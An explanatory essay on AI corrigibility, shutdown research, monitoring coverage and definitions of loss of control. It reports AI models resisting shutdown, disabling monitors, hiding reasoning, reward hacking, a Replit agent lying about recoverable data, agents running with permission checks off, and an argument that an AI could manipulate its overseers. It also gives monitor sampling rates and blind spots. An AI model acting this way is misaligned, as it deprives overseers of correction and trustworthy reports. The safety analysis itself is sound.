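Most programs do nothing to stop people from turning them off, but an AI agent that can plan might copy itself to another computer or persuade staff to leave it running. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown, and to leave people able to carry them out. It is a property of the system, whereas general control also depends on the controller. A company may have general control of an agent that isn't corrigible if the agent is too weak to resist, and it may lack general control of a corrigible agent if nobody remembers how to change the agent's instructions. The more an agent could do to resist correction, the more its controller's power depends on corrigibility.

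### The power to correct

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that a corrigible agent does:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or creates other agents.

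None of these criteria requires the agent to obey ordinary orders. Suppose a manager tells the supplier agent to pay an invoice, and the agent refuses because the invoice looks forged. The agent can still meet all four criteria if it explains its refusal honestly and lets the company change its instructions or switch it off. An agent that paid every invoice on request would fail the criteria if it quietly blocked an update to its model. Corrigibility therefore protects the company's power to correct the agent, which is the core of general control, but not the company's control over each operation.

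A corrigible agent does not have to defer to everybody. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. For example, a supplier agent would be submissive if it let a fraudster rewrite its list of bank accounts. The distinction is harder to apply when the developer, the company and the user all have some authority over the agent and want different things.

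Soares and colleagues expected capable agents to resist correction by default, because an agent that maximises some measure of success will usually score higher if it keeps running and keeps its present goal. To simplify the problem, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements. The agent should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. It should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

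Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not work. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing a button press. If it is too high, the agent gains by causing one, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues examined a scheme that gives the agent, after a press, the reward it would expect in the cases where nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent gets 10 either way. The agent therefore has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. It also has no incentive to give up even a tiny amount of reward to make the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues found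 no design that met all five requirements.

### A chatbot that should sometimes stop

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) made the problem more precise using a hypothetical, highly capable chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation, and others would be better off ending it. The chatbot first chooses how to steer the conversation. The user then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it continue (H = 1). Finally, the chatbot decides whether to shut down (S = 0) or keep running. U is the value of the outcome to the user, where 0 is neutral.

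Carey and Everitt treat the decision to comply and the shutdown as separate events, because a chatbot might agree to stop after starting a copy of itself that will keep running.

Suppose half of users would gain 1 from further conversation, half would lose 1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the chatbot manipulates nobody and stops on request, the first half gain 1 and the second half get 0. The average is 1/2, which matches the figure Carey and Everitt give for this behavior. If the chatbot kept everyone talking, the average would be 0.

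They define three conditions, the first of which is *obedience*:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means that we set the user's request to "shut down", whatever the user would otherwise have done. The chatbot must then shut down with probability 1, even in a conversation where the user would never have asked it to.

Users are *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever their information implies that continuing would, on average, be worse for them than stopping. They may also ask when they don't need to. The chatbot has to ensure vigilance, so it violates this condition if threats, deception or missing information lead users to continue when they should stop.

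*Caution* requires that shutting down the chatbot have an expected value of at least 0. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant user would have no reason to stop it. The supplier agent could fail the condition if the company had dismissed its accounts staff and could no longer pay anyone without the agent.

An agent that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt prove that its expected benefit to the user cannot be negative. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant user asks for shutdown and the obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping on average. The user therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the agent had always shut down, and caution guarantees that this would be worth at least 0:

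E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

This guarantee holds only on average, so an individual user may still do badly. It also permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because letting it continue would still be better than stopping it.

Shutdown instructability also depends on the particular person instructing the agent, as well as on the agent itself. If a careless manager replaces an attentive one, the supplier agent may stop being shutdown instructable even though nobody has changed its software.

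### Why a record of compliance is not enough

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution":

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

This means there is no chance that the user asks for shutdown *and* the agent keeps running. An agent meets the condition trivially if nobody ever asks. In that case, a chatbot with no working shutdown function would meet it too, but would fail the stronger condition, which also covers what would happen if someone did ask.

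A company that has never tried to stop its agent can truthfully report that the agent has never disobeyed a shutdown command, but that report is not evidence of control. Compliance with real shutdown requests is better evidence, though even a record of 100 out of 100 is consistent with a failure rate of just under 3% by the usual 95% standard. If the requests were all made on quiet days, the rate could also be much higher on a busy day.

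The weaker condition is still enough for the result about benefit, because the proof relies only on requests that the vigilant user actually makes. The stronger condition matters for control, because control also depends on what would happen if the user wanted something else. An agent can therefore benefit its users and have no failures on record without being under their control.

Testing the stronger condition requires making requests that would not otherwise have occurred. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests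 reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, because the task was harmless and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. This is a fair objection to a broad forecast, but the results are still a concern for a company that uses a particular agent, because compliance depended heavily on the wording. The company should test the exact command that its staff would use in an emergency.

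### Stopping without being told

An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever continuing would be worse for the user than stopping, whether or not anyone asks. Together with caution, this also guarantees a non-negative expected benefit. A practical advantage is that nobody has to supervise the agent constantly. For example, a shutdown-aligned supplier agent that was paying forged invoices overnight would stop without being told to.

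Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, because its user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed and the agent complies. But a shutdown-aligned agent need not be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. This chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops exactly when it should, but it is not shutdown instructable because it disobeys its users.

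Carey and Everitt distinguish this chatbot from one that users control by considering what would happen if people changed their minds. An agent is *non-obstructive* over a range of changes in the user's values and behaviour if, after any of them, the user would do at least as well as if the agent had shut down. The perverse chatbot is obstructive because, if its users came to care only about being obeyed, its expected value would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

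Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the user's vigilance intact. This result does not include caution, so a company could have a non-obstructive agent that would stop on command, even though stopping it would do the company too much harm.

Giving an agent good aims might not stop it from obstructing its overseers. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI system that aims to maximise the total welfare of a large population and treats its plan as settled. The system could protect this plan, which affects everyone, by influencing the few people who can overrule it so that they never do. This would harm very few people. If there were 100 overseers in a population of eight billion, even the complete loss of their welfare would reduce the total by about one part in 80 million.

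The argument depends on the system being certain of its plan. Clark accepts that a system that expected its overseers to catch real mistakes would have a reason to preserve their freedom to intervene. Thorstad similarly argues that a shutdown request is evidence that something is going wrong, so it should make an agent that cares about people more willing to stop.

### Ranking correction above the task

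Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build corrigibility into an agent by giving it five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Propose an action and wait for a person's answer.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that the agent cannot gain by acting without permission. For example, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and every breach of the fourth objective, keeping options open, counts in full. An agent that waits for permission instead of acting without it raises its deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 16 to its weighted total. At worst, it loses 8 on truthfulness, 3 on keeping options open and 2 on the task, so its total rises by at least 3.

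Nayebi's main theorem for a single decision shows that, with suitable weights, every optimal agent waits for an answer, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. However, the proof assumes part of what we want from a corrigible agent, because under the rules of the game an agent that waits and receives the answer "off" turns off. The theorem therefore shows that the agent would give people the chance to answer, but not that a real agent would turn off when told to.

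Nayebi's agent also asks for permission before every action, which amounts to operation-level control. A supplier agent built this way would send its staff several thousand requests a day, and its deference would be of little use if the staff approved them all without reading them.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In one example, letting the agent act has a value of −2, shutting it down has a value of −1, and the overseer always approves, so the agent does harm even though it waits for permission and tells the truth. In another, an agent disables its off switch and then does something useful. These examples are compatible with Carey and Everitt's result, because their guarantee also requires vigilance and caution. When Nayebi adds those two conditions, the expected benefit is again at least 0.

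A real system would have to learn the five objectives and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure in a single decision is at most a constant times the system's combined error in scoring and planning. With the weights above, the constant is 5/3, so if the combined error is 0.03, the probability is at most 5%.

The guarantee weakens quickly over longer tasks. Suppose the agent values each round's reward at 30% of the previous round's. Other things equal, Nayebi's limit on the probability of failure is then about 73,000 times as high for ten rounds as for one. The real failure rate could be far below this limit. But unless the errors are tiny, the theorem rules out very little for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

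Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For example, an agent might run some program and misbehave only if the program finishes. To check every agent of this kind, an algorithm would have to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Developers may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one they designed to be easy to check.

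Nayebi also proves that a randomised algorithm can check an agent in a reasonable time if it considers only a fixed number of steps. But a certificate for the first thousand steps doesn't cover the next thousand. A company relying on one would have to check the agent again or restart it in its original state, and by then the agent's surroundings might have changed.

### When obedience costs value

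People sometimes give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) models a robot that infers a person's preferences from the orders it receives. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with following every order. A completely obedient robot therefore has no autonomy advantage. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of that person does better by sometimes disobeying. Complete obedience is best only if the person always gives the best possible order.

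The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a completely obedient one. If the supplier agent's model of the company includes price and delivery times but not sanctions, an order to stop buying from the cheapest and fastest supplier would look like a mistake to the agent. Irrelevant extra features in the model make the robot more obedient.

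Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should almost always follow the first order it receives, so early disobedience is a warning that its model is incomplete. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. They rely on proofs and on simulations with randomly generated preferences, but real people's mistakes may follow different patterns.

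A company could let its agent question ordinary orders but require it to obey a command to stop. This would sacrifice little, since people rarely give such commands. But the agent needs a reason to obey them that still holds when its model of what people want is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which agents learn human preferences by observing what people do. These agents follow a shutdown command because it is evidence about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error removes that incentive. Such an error may also be the reason someone wants to stop the agent, so the incentive can disappear when it is most needed.

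### Rewriting the goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose an agent must cross a grid to reach a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables such requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request, but only 5 if it accepts them, because it may never arrive. The detour to the button is worth 9. An ordinary agent would take the direct route and refuse requests, and if its developers banned refusal, it would take the detour.

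Hudson first lets the agent refuse updates, including shutdown, without penalty, which makes the detour a waste of effort. The new goal scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, such as 0.1, if it accepts. On the direct route, the agent now scores 10 if it refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown on the way. It receives its score when it chooses an action and does not count later rewards, so it gains nothing by altering its own goal.

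Hudson proves that this works without reducing performance before an update request arrives, provided that the original goal does not include its own preservation. Elliott Thornley and others propose training agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose at random between a short run and a much more productive long one.

Hudson tested the idea on grids and on three language models. The models received programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. A prompt that gave them the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%. It did not make the models more honest about the task. They still cheated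 in 92% of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

These results come from a prompt, so they partly measure how well the models follow instructions, and training might produce different behaviour. The theory also has a practical gap, because an agent with the new goal has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates in some other way if it can do so without giving anything up. A separate version for agents that create other agents assumes that developers can identify the actions that would create incorrigible agents.

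### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that an AI model's only goal should be to help a designated person, the principal, to understand, correct and control it. Any other goal might give the model a reason to resist correction. A purely corrigible model would preserve itself only so that the principal could keep using it, and would shut down as soon as the principal asked.

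Potham and Harms's version of corrigibility demands more obedience than the criteria of Soares and colleagues, because they treat the principal's spoken commands as part of the power to correct. In one of their training examples, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, but the agent gives the usable tins to a food bank. They count this as a failure, along with an agent's refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

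Such a model would be about as safe as its principal. Potham and Harms therefore call for legal liability, audits and technical limits that apply regardless of what the principal orders. It is unclear how those limits would fit the rest of the proposal. If they are goals of the model, corrigibility is no longer its only goal. If they are outside the model, somebody has to control them, and that person may need protection from the principal.

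Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because a corrigible model would look for ways to help its principal control it better. But a model with a slightly wrong idea of what control means might get better at providing the wrong thing. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

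### Noticing in time

If one of these designs worked, people could stop or change an agent without having to outwit it or keep it from disabling its off switch. For changes short of shutdown, the agent must also be able to learn from the correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes "structural incorrigibility", in which an agent that modifies itself loses this ability without any hostile intent. For example, the supplier agent might accept a correction about one forged invoice but keep paying similar forgeries from other firms.

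People would still have to notice a problem soon enough to prevent the harm. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone requests an update. Carey and Everitt's guarantee assumes that the user asks the agent to stop whenever the available information warrants it, but that information may be poor. For example, a vigilant manager who sees only monthly totals has no reason to stop an agent that began paying forged invoices yesterday.

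A corrigible agent would help by answering questions honestly and reporting a broken off switch. But it can report only problems it recognises. If the supplier agent mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one, it will honestly tell the manager that nothing is wrong.

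## When monitoring amounts to control

A manager who cannot rely on the supplier agent to recognise a forged invoice needs another way to detect it, and the obvious one is to monitor what the agent does. Monitoring contributes to operation-level control only if it can hold a payment back until a check is finished, because watching a payment does not stop it.

Anthropic has used monitoring both to review its models' actions afterwards and to block them beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), software previously reviewed a sample of the transcripts from most of its models' test runs after the runs had ended. In the summer of 2026, the company added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, to detect attempts to break out of the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends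 the task and alerts a person.

Monitoring supports general control by showing people when to use the power they already have to correct a system. It helps only if they can act before the harm is beyond repair. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. Although it noticed the problem days late, it could still correct it because the earlier copy existed. Going back to that copy would not have undone actions outside training, such as emails to suppliers, if the model had taken any during those days.

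Models can also behave differently simply because they are being watched. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. This effect has some benefit, but the controller can't enforce it because it depends on how the model reacts. It also makes test results harder to interpret, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse elsewhere.

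### Kinds of oversight

Manheim and Homewood classify most of these activities as oversight. They call oversight active if people are involved in real time, and passive if people come in only after an alert or after the event. They also call it preventive if it aims to stop a failure, and remedial if it repairs one.

Manheim and Homewood's example of active, preventive oversight is red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses before deployment. The supplier company could send its agent a batch of forged invoices before connecting it to the bank. An anomaly detector is passive but preventive. It might alert a clerk when the agent is about to pay a firm for the first time, and the clerk would do nothing until then. A clerk who follows the agent's emails through the day and corrects its mistakes as they appear is providing active, remedial oversight. If the clerk instead reads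 the payments the next morning and asks the bank to reverse the bad ones, the oversight is passive and remedial. Manheim and Homewood mention banks, which catch some fraud only after a payment but soon enough to reverse it.

Some passive oversight, such as an accident report, neither prevents nor repairs the failure it covers, though it may stop the same thing from happening again or warn other firms. Manheim and Homewood think such methods are not enough to prevent loss of control.

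They also point out that preventive oversight requires control. Red-teaming protects nobody if the company finds that the agent pays forged invoices and then connects it to the bank anyway. An alert about a new supplier is useless if the clerk cannot hold the payment. A company that lists its monitors as safeguards should therefore be able to name, for each one, the control somebody would use to act on its findings.

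The boundary between the two can depend on where we draw the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with an inspector at the end who rejects faulty products. We could treat the inspector as oversight of an automated line, or as part of a single system with a human in the loop. They leave this choice to management, provided the documentation states what the inspector is meant to achieve. For our purposes, the label matters less than whether a faulty product can leave the factory before the inspector has seen it.

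### How much a monitor sees

What a monitor can show depends on its coverage (the share of activity it examines), its delay, its error rate, and its independence from the system it watches. Developers have published the most about coverage.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's report of the same name, gives the rates at which Anthropic monitors its internal traffic. The monitors are Claude models that read the traffic after it occurs.

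| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

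The coverage in the first row is less complete than it looks, because a monitor that reads only the output may not have access to the user's request, which can determine whether a deletion is fine or disastrous. About half of the text from agent software also reaches a monitor that reads the input. These figures predate the end of August, when Anthropic reported that it had extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

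Sampling is much better at finding a recurring fault than a single harmful act. Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of an agent's actions and recognises every harmful one it reads. It will miss a single harmful action 499 times out of 500. If a fault causes 100 harmful actions, the monitor has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and the chance reaches 50% at about 350 harmful actions. If the monitor reads 25% of actions, ten harmful actions are enough for a 94% chance. Sampling can therefore support general control over faults that recur and do little harm each time, because the company needs to notice the fault only once to start correcting it. It cannot provide operation-level control, and it protects poorly against acts that would be disastrous even if they happened only once.

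Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple metric when nothing better exists. If a monitor reads 25% of harmful actions and recognises 90% of those, and staff fix 80% of the ones it recognises, the company fixes 18% of all harmful actions. Perfect detection would raise this to only 20%. For a much higher figure, the monitor would have to read more of the actions.

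Random sampling also depends on every action being in the pool. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case at the company in which one employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automatic monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

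In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external deployment for signs of misalignment. It said this monitoring is similar to its internal monitoring and requires significant computing power. Checking all tool use avoids the risk that a sample will leave out a misaligned action. But the monitoring may still examine an action too late or fail to recognise it as misaligned.

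### Delay

The delay that matters runs from the harmful act until someone has dealt with it. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to access Anthropic's models, including one that the company had not generally released. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to access that model for roughly two weeks, so the response time was only a small part of the delay.

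People review only a small part of what Anthropic's monitors flag. A second stage of software filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers. That number doesn't measure how long a serious case waits for review, but even a same-day review would come too late to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

Faster monitoring isn't better in every respect, though, because checking each action immediately cannot reveal a pattern that takes three weeks to develop. Anthropic has given this as a reason to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, and says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. A slower review could also catch a fraudulent invoice that the supplier agent pays in small instalments.

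### Errors in both directions

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported testing its training monitor on realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to have raised a serious alarm. The rest were kinds of cheating that it tended to miss, so a model that had learned one of them could have kept using it for some time. The test covered only kinds of cheating that Anthropic already knew about.

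False alarms matter too, because they affect how people treat real ones. Suppose the supplier agent takes 5,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce about 54 alerts a day, about 50 of them false. A clerk who has correctly dismissed eleven alerts will be inclined to dismiss the twelfth. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

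The number of alerts is also weak evidence of how well a model behaves. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning it is harder to tell from the outside what Astra is doing. Astra might therefore have misbehaved less, or the monitor might have missed more of its misbehaviour. Less misbehaviour seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, but the count alone cannot establish that.

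### Independence

A monitor that depends on the system it watches may fail when that system does. The clearest case is asking an agent to report on itself. After the Replit coding agent deleted a production database, it created more than 4,000 fake user records and told its user that restoring the data was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that this false answer delayed the recovery. An independent record of backups would have shown that the data could be restored.

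Using a separate AI model is better, but Anthropic's monitors come from the same family as the models they watch and may share some of their faults. Anthropic accepts that models which rarely misbehave can help to supervise one another only if there is reason to expect their failures to be independent. It also avoids training its models directly against its monitors. A model trained until a monitor stopped flagging problems might have learned to behave well, or only to satisfy that monitor, and the developer could no longer use the monitor to find out which. When a monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic instead looks for the cause and designs separate training to address it.

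This separation has not been perfect. A technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the software that scores training in about 8% of one type of training episode. Anthropic is unsure how much this affected the model, but the exposure may have made the reasoning less informative to anyone who monitors it.

A single fault can also disable both a safeguard and the records that should reveal its failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so anyone checking the log would have found no warnings. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months. It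 later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects more broadly to the company's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions into real websites only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. It had concentrated its monitors on other activity, so the late discovery doesn't show that they are useless, but it does mean that a lack of alerts is reassuring only about activity that a monitor covered.

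### Warning signs

Monitoring for general control can also mean watching for signs that a system, or a generation of systems, is becoming harder to correct. For this purpose, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. In this method, an *indicator* is something to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening.

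The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing the wrong goal. In one example, a game-playing agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level, and it kept running right after researchers moved the coin. Drift is a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

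The indications determine a warning level:

- **Level 0:** no indicators observed anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indications only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** a consistent pattern of incidents across different deployments or uses.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
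- **Level 5:** compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm.

The scheme's purpose is to let companies and governments agree on their responses before a crisis. Those responses could make it part of general control. If a company's plan for Level 3 is to withdraw an agent's access to the bank, and somebody has the authority and means to do it, the warning leads to a correction. A plan that only calls for a meeting gives the company a better description of the problem without correcting it. Waiting until Level 5 to respond is almost by definition too late, because corrections no longer work at that level.

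The levels need sharper boundaries before anyone could attach automatic responses to them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues associate the Replit agent's conduct with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, which are marks of Level 4. But they describe it as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2, so two officials could read the same incident report and choose different emergency plans.

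A low level may also mean that nobody is checking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that failures could go undetected for long periods in countries with little capacity to audit AI systems. The indicators also mostly concern what the AI does, so a company could observe none of them and still have an off switch that doesn't work.

### Safety without trusting the model

Corrigibility would make an agent willing to accept correction, but research on "AI control" starts from the possibility that the agent isn't willing. It aims to keep the use of a model safe even if the model is misaligned. The subtitle of a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues describes this aim as "Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion". Manheim and Homewood count part of this work as control in their sense, but class its red-teaming as oversight.

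AI control research uses checks on individual operations to support the claim that using a model is unlikely to lead to serious harm. For this, the checks have to cover every kind of operation through which the model could do serious harm, including harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps. Their error rate also has to stay low if the model is trying to cause harm, which a test on unintentional mistakes cannot establish. Developers can make such arguments in a safety case, but the evidence has to support the claim about overall outcomes, and a good average error rate is not enough to do that.

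Even a sound argument of this kind would not establish general control, because blocking an agent's harmful payments does not let anyone change its aims.

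## What counts as losing control

If the supplier agent pays a firm that its instructions forbid it to pay, the company has lost operation-level control of that payment, though it may still be able to correct the agent or switch it off within a minute. The company loses general control if the contractor who set up the agent leaves and nobody else can change or stop it. This is a loss of control even if the agent pays every bill correctly, because the company couldn't correct it if a payment went wrong.

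Older industries use the phrase "loss of control" in more than one sense. Stix and colleagues found that in road safety it can mean a skid away from the driver's intended path, which the driver may correct a moment later. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, or a remote pilot being unable to command a drone at all. Ordinary usage therefore doesn't settle whether a loss of control has to last.

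### Two official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It explicitly distinguishes these cases from unintended behaviour by today's systems. The previous edition required "no clear path to regaining control", wording that the *2026 Singapore Consensus* still uses. Stix and colleagues had objected that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is very difficult counted, which they do under the new wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which makes sense because responders can help regain control only where that is possible.

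The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides developers on the EU's AI Act, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, losing any one of these abilities counts as losing control, even if the loss is easy to reverse. Modifying and shutting down are powers of general control. "Reliably direct" could mean either setting a model's aims or having it follow each instruction.

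If control means having each instruction followed, Replit's deleted database and Operator's unrequested eggs were both losses of control. Stix and colleagues reject this reading. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and an unrequested purchase of a dozen eggs doesn't meet that standard. The Code's drafters probably did mean to exclude such cases, but this argument concerns the size of the harm and doesn't show that the user controlled the purchase. The same fault in an agent used by a million companies might well qualify, even if each company could switch its agent off.

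US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 with a much broader definition. It counts a system as out of control if, among other things, it breaks its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope or subverts its shutdown mechanism. The two supplier cases show how much the definitions differ.

| Definition | A forbidden payment by an agent that still stops when told | Correct payments by an agent that nobody can change or stop |
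|---|---|---|
| Loss of operation-level control | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Loss of general control | No | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | Only on the broad reading | Yes, if the effects could be large enough |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Not unless the agent has misbehaved |

The bill defines loss of control by what the AI does, so it doesn't cover the agent that nobody can stop. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and the case of the departed contractor is a small example.

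### Three grades of loss

Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead of a single definition. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain, and they don't think it should count as loss of control. A *bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can eventually contain it, but with difficulty. A *strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

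They developed these grades by reading 130 works on the risks of advanced AI. Forty described a scenario that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and 12 of those were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, which is the threshold the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios exceeded it, with costs starting at $30 billion. Eight were bounded losses and four ended in extinction.

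Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small incidents. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people writing about future disasters have little reason to mention small ones such as an unwanted grocery order. The sample shows what worries researchers most, which is not quite the same as what they think the phrase means.

A typical deviation is a loss of operation-level control that leaves general control intact. The agent does something it shouldn't, and somebody stops it without much effort or expense. In a bounded loss, people lose general control for a time, or can use it only with great effort or expense. In one of the scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically before people manage to take the systems offline. In a strict loss, people never regain general control.

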